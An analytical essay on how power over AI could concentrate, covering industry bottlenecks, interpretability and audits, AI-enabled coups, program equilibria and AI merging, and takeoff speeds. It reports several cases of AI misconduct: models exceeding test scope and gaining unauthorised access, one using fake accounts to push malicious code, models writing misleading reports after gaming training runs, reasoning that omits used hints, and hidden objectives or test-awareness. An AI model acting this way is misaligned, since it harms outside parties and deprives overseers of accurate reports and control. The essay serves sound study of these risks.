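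IBM soon lost control of the design. In 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did. The next year IBM introduced a new internal connection that rivals would have to pay to use, but the rivals developed an alternative. IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005. However, an American judge found in 1999 that Microsoft had recently held at least 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers. That gives a Herfindahl index of at least 95² = 9,025 for operating systems, even though customers could choose among many computer assemblers.

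The profits went to Microsoft because its operating system had no close substitute. Suppose customers will pay $1,000 for a computer, the hardware and assembly cost $600, and each copy of the operating system costs nothing to make. Competition forces the assemblers to charge about $600 for their part, so a company with the only suitable operating system can charge up to $400. If two companies sold interchangeable operating systems, competition would push that price towards zero and customers would keep most of the $400. Real operating systems weren't interchangeable, because people wanted the programs written for Microsoft's system, and programmers wrote for the system that most people had. Intel's position was similar but weaker, since AMD also made processors that ran the same programs.

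### Which part of AI could become indispensable?

The personal computer industry suggests that modularity spreads power among suppliers only if no single part becomes indispensable. If one part does, as the operating system did, competition among the makers of the other parts can even enrich its owner, because people buy more computers when they are cheaper, and each one needs an operating system.

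Advanced chips are the strongest candidate for a bottleneck in AI. TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print their finest features. Nvidia also has an advantage because many AI programs rely on its CUDA software, though Google trains leading models on its own chips. If modular designs let more companies build AI products, they will probably increase demand for what these suppliers sell.

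A base model could also become indispensable if it could do valuable work that no other model could, or if the companies that publish good open weights stopped doing so. Adapters and merged models already depend on particular bases, but for now their makers can choose among several, and most applications can switch models because they communicate with them in text.

The company whose assistant people use to access AI could gain the position Microsoft once held. Suppose the assistant holds a customer's past conversations, files, passwords and payment details. The company could decide which models and tools the customer uses, and charge their makers for access to the customer. A rival with a better model might still fail to win that customer, because switching would mean moving all of this to a new assistant. Apple and Google could gain similar control through their phone operating systems.

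Power is less likely to concentrate in the protocols that connect these parts, because anyone can use them without paying a fee. Anthropic handed the Model Context Protocol to an industry foundation in December 2025, which makes it harder for one company to change the rules the way IBM could. A large company could still add features that work only with its own products, and customers might come to rely on them.

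A supplier's power depends partly on how long its customers would need to replace it. A company cut off by its model supplier could often move its application to another model within weeks, although it would have to retrain any adapters. A chip designer cut off by TSMC might wait years for enough capacity elsewhere, because an advanced chip factory takes that long to build.

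## Who gains power when an AI's workings can be read?

A company that relies on someone else's AI model has to trust that the model works for the company, and not for its supplier or a third party. If the company could read the model's workings, it could check this. But the supplier, a regulator or a rival's AI could also inspect the model for their own purposes, and each would gain a different kind of power by doing so.

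### An owner who can check for loyalty

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the elite units chosen for the assault balked, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state or a company's chief executive could have them trained to obey one person. They also warn of loyalties that someone has hidden in an AI, and of a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

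Copying and legibility would help a plotter in different ways. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI command the units instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the plotter's chance is close to 90 per cent. A plotter who could also read the AI well enough to confirm its loyalty would be nearly certain of success. (Human commanders watch one another before deciding, so 12 per cent is probably too low.)

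Testing an AI's behaviour is a poor substitute for reading its workings, because nobody can rehearse a coup realistically without revealing the plan. An AI that obeyed in every drill might still refuse during the real coup, or use the coup to take power for itself. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI whose workings can't be read might therefore deter a cautious plotter. It wouldn't deter a reckless one, and it is dangerous for other reasons, so few people would want to keep it unreadable as a safeguard against coups.

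A better safeguard would be to train military and government AI to obey the law instead of an individual. Legislators and courts would then also want to inspect the systems to confirm that the developers had done this.

### Outsiders looking for hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to work as intended while secretly advancing the aims of a person or small group. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that outsiders might find such a loyalty very hard to detect if one company had much more sophisticated AI than everyone else. AI systems help build their successors, so a loyalty planted once could pass to later models that governments and armies use.

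A 2025 experiment suggests that detecting a model's hidden objective depends heavily on access to its workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study its internals and training data worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the result is only suggestive, and a loyalty that someone seriously wanted to conceal might be harder to find.

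Even a good audit could leave outsiders unsure what to do. Suppose one model in a thousand has a hidden loyalty, and an audit flags 90 per cent of those models but also 5 per cent of the rest. Of a million models, it would flag 900 with a hidden loyalty and 49,950 without one, so a flagged model would have less than a 2 per cent chance of having one. A regulator would struggle to justify banning a product on that basis. The audit might still deter someone from building in a hidden loyalty, because their model would have a 90 per cent chance of being flagged for a closer look.

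Hadshar considers such audits quite tractable, but warns that people in authority might remove safeguards once they become inconvenient. An auditor also gains some power over the companies it audits. If a single government were the only outsider allowed to inspect every leading model, it could withhold approval as leverage, and its own systems might go unexamined.

Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to check. A hospital that downloads Kimi K3 can hire anyone it likes to study the weights, though not the training data. A customer of a closed model has to rely on the developer or on outsiders the developer gives access to. Better tools for reading weights would therefore help everyone who uses open models, but for closed models they would mainly help the developer.

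### How much people can read in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to read a model from its internal activity. At each layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, x, and one common method trains a second network to rewrite it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, or "feature", and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, so that a few features account for each piece of text. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched a recognisable idea. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began describing itself as the bridge. In 2025 the company traced how features influenced one another in a later model, and found that it chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. The researchers estimated that this tracing gave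 a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tools have improved since, but finding what a feature does on one prompt is still far from proving that no feature makes the model secretly serve someone.

It is much easier to read what a model writes while it reasons. This is useful evidence, but models sometimes leave things out. In a 2025 test, Anthropic slipped hints into questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Training can make the problem worse if a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to write what the grader likes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights the company's admission that training had exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

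Developers can also search records of what their models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The scan missed a fourth, which Anthropic found in August after noticing overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

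Only Anthropic, as the owner, could have searched on that scale, yet a request from outside led it to the fourth incident. Anthropic also relied on one of its own models to do most of the reading. That may be unavoidable with millions of transcripts, but the reviewing model might share any fault common to the whole family of models.

People who agree about what a model did may still disagree about why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, of the model Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*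 (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were in a test. Either would lead to good behaviour in tests, so more tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but a reliable way of reading the models' aims could.

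The company's own safety case shows the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have unknown, severe misalignment (aims that conflict with what their developers intended) in all situations. It gives four reasons, based on earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the actual training process, and tests of the finished models. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them justifies more confidence only if they wouldn't all fail together, and a model that recognised tests could undermine more than one. The report lists that possibility among its limitations. It also rates deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a planted loyalty, as a low risk.

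### What the developer, the reviewer and the public see

Anthropic wrote an internal and a public version of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

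The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful member of the public would probably have rated it too highly. The reviewers still saw less than the company did, because they had the internal report but none of the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

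METR had much more private data for two assessments it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions but not their contents. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives outsiders more reason to want to see it for themselves.

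Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial concern, and possibly a safety concern too, but removing the information also keeps it from the public. The reasoning summaries that Anthropic uses to hinder distillation also give outsiders less to inspect.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because people can't tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator is rigorous or just friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, also points out that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists, but they gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, so they might choose a different balance between safety and speed. The evaluator's judgement matters more because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an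 AI might try to undermine human control.

Evaluators have gained some access this year. When METR (2026) reviewed the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But companies can usually withdraw the access they grant. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models, and the US government had declined to publish the security framework it was using.

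So far, legibility has favoured the owners of AI systems. Part of the reason is technical, since nobody can read a frontier model's aims directly. The rest is who has the right to inspect these models, which a law could change without any advance in interpretability.

### AIs that can read one another

If AIs could inspect each other, they might be able to make agreements that people can't. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3.

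In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other's text before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the original program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

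Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, in any such game, programs can make any outcome stable as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to, which in this game is 1. The outcome needn't be fair. If the shared program has the first player cooperate half the time and the second player always cooperate, the first gets an average of (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and the second gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The second player still has no reason to deviate, since the punishment would leave it with 1. Players who can read each other's code can therefore keep an agreement, but their relative strength may determine its terms.

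With more players, the same trick can produce blocs. Imagine ten AIs that each play the game once with each of the other nine. Six of them run one matching program and four run another. A member of the large bloc gets 3 from each of its five partners and 1 from each of the four outsiders, for a total of 19. A member of the small bloc gets 15 (3 × 3 + 6 × 1), but would get 21 by switching to the large bloc's program. Each switch makes the next one more attractive, until all ten run the same program and get 27 each.

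That final bloc is a singleton if the program gives its ten members one set of aims and a common way of making decisions. If the program only forbids them to attack each other, they remain ten independent powers, each with its own aims and protected by the others' promise to punish an attacker. That would be a stable multipolar outcome.

Wei Dai expects AIs to go further and merge. Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that AIs could combine their utility functions, the formulas that rank how good each outcome is for them. Two AIs might build a successor that maximises

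U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w reflects their bargaining strength. They could both gain from this if the alternative is war. Suppose they are fighting over resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and the first would win it 70 per cent of the time. On average, war gives the first AI 56 and the second 24. Any merger that gives the first between 56 and 76 is better for both. Human states face the same arithmetic and still fight, partly because neither side can be sure that the other will keep its word.

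Dai used this idea to answer Robin Hanson, who had hoped that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots as long as the robots obeyed the law, much as retirees can in a foreign country. Hanson's hope depends on the robots needing the law to keep peace among themselves. If they could merge instead, they wouldn't need it, and preserving today's legal institutions might do little to protect people. Dai also noted that an AI designed to let people shut it down apparently couldn't merge with one that wasn't, so the safer AI might lose out to rivals that were free to combine. The argument is weaker if AIs remain under the control of many human owners, because those owners would have to approve a merger and could insist that the merged AI partly serve their aims.

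Real neural networks are far from meeting the conditions these arguments assume. Tennenholtz's program compares texts character by character, so an extra space is enough to make it defect. Two copies of the same open-weight model could pass this test, but rival powers' models would fail it even if both were peaceful. Even matching weights would not be enough, since a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. Each side would also have to prove, through inspectors or tamper-proof hardware, that it was running the file it showed and wouldn't replace it the next day.

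Theorists have looked for programs that don't need an exact match. One kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. This works for short programs in a game with two moves, but for a frontier model someone would first have to define "cooperate" precisely enough to prove anything about it. Another kind, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. To avoid an endless loop of simulations, it skips the simulation with a small probability ε and cooperates immediately. With ε at 5 per cent, two such programs always cooperate, after an average of about 1/ε = 20 steps. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* found that programs of this general kind can't achieve every outcome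 in Tennenholtz's result unless they share a source of randomness, such as a dice roll that both can see.

Simulating another AI doesn't require anyone to understand it, so simulation is the most plausible option for neural networks. But a model that recognised it was in a simulation might behave better than it would in reality. A government that handed its rival the weights to run would also be giving away the model, so both would need a neutral site or a machine that neither could copy from. For now, two governments that wanted their AIs to trust each other would do better to rely on ordinary treaties and inspectors.

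### Making society readable to the state

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" for something different, which was how governments made people and land readable to officials. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take permanent surnames from an official catalogue so that clerks could track who owed taxes. Standard weights, land registers and straight streets served similar purposes. Scott's most famous warning was about simplification. German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species that were easy to count and fell, and the second generation of trees grew poorly because the plan ignored much of what kept a forest healthy.

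States reorganised people's lives into simpler forms partly because a clerk could handle only a few standard facts about each person. AI removes some of that limit because it can read handwritten letters, photographs and millions of conversations as they are, so a government no longer has to reorganise people's lives before examining them. This might prevent some of the disasters Scott described, because planners could consider more local detail. It would also make close control easier. Citizens and journalists can use the same tools, but only on the government records they can get.

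A state can use a model to learn about people even if the model's own workings can't be read. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims for childcare benefits to check. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of whom couldn't find out why the authority had singled them out. Harsh rules and discrimination also contributed to the scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

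## When does a lead of a few months become lasting dominance?

If a rival needs four months to match a developer's best model, then for four months the developer can do things nobody else can. In most industries, a lead like that would bring some extra sales and then disappear. In AI, it could bring far more if models improved so quickly that four months covered several generations, or if the leader used the time to do something its rivals couldn't undo.

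The speed of progress can therefore reverse the effect of a design trait. When AI improves slowly, cheap copying tends to help followers, who can steal, distil or download a model while it is still nearly the best. If progress is fast, the owner could run thousands of copies as researchers, and they might build a much better model before the first one leaks. Similarly, low training costs should let in many developers if progress is slow, but if a much better design appeared suddenly, the first team to find it might win before the others had started.

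### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The holder might choose not to use it, and then no singleton would form.

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff took hours or days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had begun its own. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff lasting months or years could produce either result.

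To turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage, a developer or government would probably need most of the following:

- AI that is better at work that matters in a conflict, such as hacking or designing weapons, and not just at tests
- enough chips to run many copies
- factories, robots, money or willing people through which the AI can act in the physical world
- security good enough to stop rivals from stealing the model or destroying the data centres
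- a defence against weapons that rivals already have, including nuclear missiles on submarines
- confidence that the AI will obey, and that the leader's own staff or government won't intervene
- the will to act before the lead disappears

Some leads also grow by themselves. In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a winner pulls further ahead if each win makes the next one easier, or if it can seize assets using far fewer resources than it gains. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that took over poorly secured computers on the internet and then defended them against other AIs.

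The United States once had a much longer lead in a technology that looked decisive. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did. But it had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and little desire for another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, but the American government never issued such an ultimatum. By the time the United States had well over a hundred bombs, its monopoly was nearly over.

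### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose an AI's capability doubles every D months, and a follower takes the same path L months behind the leader. The leader's capability is then

2^(L/D)

times the follower's. Four months was the average lag that Epoch AI measured for open models in early 2026. The doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months below come from METR, which tracks the length of task that AI models can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that this doubled about every seven months. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

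| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead | With an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, a follower four months behind would have a model that can do tasks of about 12.5 hours. These figures are only an illustration, because task length isn't the same as power. The follower might finish a longer job by splitting it into two parts or running twice as many copies. But extra copies might not help at all if the job were to find a flaw that only the better model could detect.

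Task length isn't an even scale of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But METR measures it mostly on software tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

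The calculation also assumes that the follower stays four months behind however fast progress becomes. This is plausible if the lag comes from something AI can't speed up much, such as building a data centre. If the lag comes mainly from research, the follower's own AI should shorten it. If the leader were always 1.26 times as capable as the follower, the follower would be four months behind when capability doubled every 12 months, but only ten days behind when it doubled every month.

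A fixed lag matters most if each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. All the doublings together would take 24 months. A follower that started four months later would finish its third doubling in month 25, a month after the leader had finished them all. In reality, some physical limit would stop the leader, and the follower would reach the same limit four months later, unless the leader had used those months to block the follower.

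### First movers in farming, industry and AI

In 2011, the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether one small project could improve its AI so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson compared this with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which had enormously sped up economic growth. Humans displaced their closest competitors almost entirely, because the species had little way to share knowledge with each other. He put the split for farming at roughly fifty-fifty between the first farmers, who spread and took territory, and the locals who copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from its early start in industry but didn't take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, but its regions depended on one another and outsiders could copy them.

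In Hanson's view, first movers take a smaller share when others can copy them or trade with them. He expected AI to follow the pattern of farming and industry, though he thought Yudkowsky's scenario was likely enough that somebody should work on it.

Yudkowsky replied that AI might be more like the arrival of humans. He compared AI projects, which then shared little with one another, to separate species. He guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a mind. Once one project had them, he argued, its AI could absorb human knowledge from the internet and think at the speed of a computer. A mind running a million times faster than a person would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

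Hanson pointed out that everyone else had fast computers too, so the winner would need a design advantage. He doubted that design alone could be worth so much. If someone built a better-planned city in the desert, few New Yorkers would move there, because most of a city's value comes from the people and businesses already in it. He thought most of a mind's power similarly came from a huge store of knowledge and routines.

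An audience member objected that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for mines and factories. Yudkowsky answered that early humans had no control over ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, yet they built factories much faster than evolution had built ribosomes. An AI might start by emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory that could return the proteins within 72 hours. But his answer doesn't establish that the remaining steps would take months instead of years, and a leader with a four-month advantage would need them to take less than four months.

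Hanson did accept that a first mover could win a great deal if brain emulation arrived suddenly and computing was cheap. A nearly correct emulation might not work at all, while a correct one would do everything a person can. Whoever first built a correct one could then immediately run a vast number of copies. But Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point.

Since then, AI has become a large industry with many suppliers, which fits Hanson's comparison better than Yudkowsky's small team. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has taken up Hanson's side, has said the question now is whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively into a $300 trillion one.

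### A cheap design with one winner

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the small-team scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expected language models to fall short of full human ability and to be replaced by a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. The brain learns from far less data than a language model and uses little power, so Byrnes thought this kind of AI might need very little compute.

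Training costs that low would normally let many developers compete. But Byrnes thought the new design would attract little attention until it began to do something impressive, and that very little work would then remain before superintelligence. He guessed it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months, and rivals might still be deciding whether to copy the design when the team finished.

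However, a cheap design could also make the race closer by letting more teams compete. In his 2008 list of factors, Hanson notes that the more competitors there are, the less the best one tends to exceed the second best. Suppose n teams would each finish at a random time within the same five years. The average gap between first and second would then be 60/(n + 1) months, which is six months for nine teams and one month for 59. For one team to win outright, the final stage has to be shorter than the gap. Byrnes's scenario is therefore most plausible if few people are pursuing the right idea, or if the final stage takes weeks.

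Language models also look less likely to stall than they did in 2025. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that one of OpenAI's recent models has begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Byrnes could still be right that a much cheaper design exists. But a large company could use its language models to look for that design, and it would already have the chips to run many copies of it.

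### Can gradual progress also produce a winner?

Christiano expects powerful AI to have weaker but still useful predecessors. If a company can build something remarkable this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version last year. Before any AI is great at improving itself, there should be AI that is mediocre at it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling now takes about 25 years. In such a gradual takeoff, many companies and governments would have strong AI before anyone had superintelligence, and none would have complete control. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

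Yudkowsky doubts that the transition would look gradual to the people living through it. Laws could keep early AI out of the economy, and AI could hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. He also thinks some inventions have a threshold, as the atomic bomb did, and that a modest change in the brains of our ancestors turned animals with little influence into a species that builds spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. AI companies constantly look for useful improvements and should find the easy ones early. This is a good reason not to expect large jumps in skills that companies can measure and sell, but a weaker one for skills they haven't thought to test.

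In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that gradual progress might not prevent dominance, because the faster technology advances, the shorter the lead a country or company needs to overpower the rest. If output doubles every 25 years, it grows 2.3-fold in 30 years. The same growth would take less than five years if output doubled every four years, and about 14 months if it doubled every year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes periods of growth at both of these faster rates, so a lead of a year or two could then give as much advantage as a 30-year lead does today.

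In his argument, Kokotajlo doesn't explain how a leader would get or keep such a lead when its rivals can copy it. The leader could keep its methods secret while still learning from everyone else's, or use its AI to do research that its rivals' AI couldn't do.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

There is now some direct evidence on this last possibility. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on these estimates, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

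Suppose a leader gets this speedup and a follower four months behind gets none. Over the next year, the leader would make 20.4 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the gap would grow from 4 months to 12.4. If the follower could buy or download AI that helped it just as much, the gap wouldn't grow. How a developer uses AI in its own research may therefore matter more than any one model. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest it considers this information valuable.

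OpenAI's record of its base models also points to faster progress. A base model has finished pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how well 13 models predict the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The measure, log-perplexity, is the same −ln loss that distillation reduces, averaged over the text's tokens, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

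*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the old pace, a developer that matched OpenAI's models four months late would have been about 0.007 behind. At the new pace, it would be 0.052 behind, which is as much as loss used to fall in 28 months and nearly two-thirds of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

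This measure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 despite nearly three years of progress, most of which must have come from later stages of training. A follower with a worse base model could therefore make up some of the difference in later training. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. The curve also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. But Pachocki thinks AI could bring a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If those advances stayed secret, followers could fall further behind even with the same number of chips.

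AI was much less impressive when it had to invent a training method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to find a new method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method's paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slow its own method was, apparently by copying older ideas. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote misleading reports.

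This test covered one task, and AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments without inventing anything. But the result suggests that leaders still rely on human researchers for new methods, and those researchers can publish or change jobs. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, but they couldn't fully match its results. Even a follower with good AI may therefore need skilled people to make a published method work.

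The larger question is whether research will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. Progress accelerates if, each time round, a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 10 per cent. If it leads to less, the effect gradually fades. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate this research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and a shortage of chips may still limit them later. Followers with plenty of chips could then stay close to the leader, while those without would fall behind even if their AI researchers were equally good.

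Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are more confident. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. By their definition, a company would roughly rather have only these AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts rely heavily on METR's uncertain estimate, so they aren't independent evidence. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was also somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions had gone at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

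If the new forecast is right, the first company with such a researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed, while a company four months behind still depended mainly on people. The follower would have the best chance of catching up if it got a similar model before those copies had achieved much, or if the leader slowed down. If the leader stopped improving its models and the follower kept its old pace, the follower would catch up in four months.

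## Who holds power over frontier AI in late 2026, and did its traits predict it?

In November 2026, three rankings of AI models put three different American companies first. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, rented nearly all their chips from other companies.

### Who makes the best models

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of science, coding, office work and general knowledge into an index out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place with about 62, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

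The website Arena ranks models by popularity, asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Google's models took the top three places in the third week of November, Meta's best came fourth and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) instead ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

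The differences in popularity are small. On a standard Elo scale, if one model's rating is d points higher than another's, voters should prefer it with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Gemini 4 Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 24 points, which means voters should prefer Gemini about 53 per cent of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, ranked 22nd but was only 39 points behind the leader, so it should win about 44 per cent of direct comparisons with the leader. Many everyday questions are probably too easy to separate these models.

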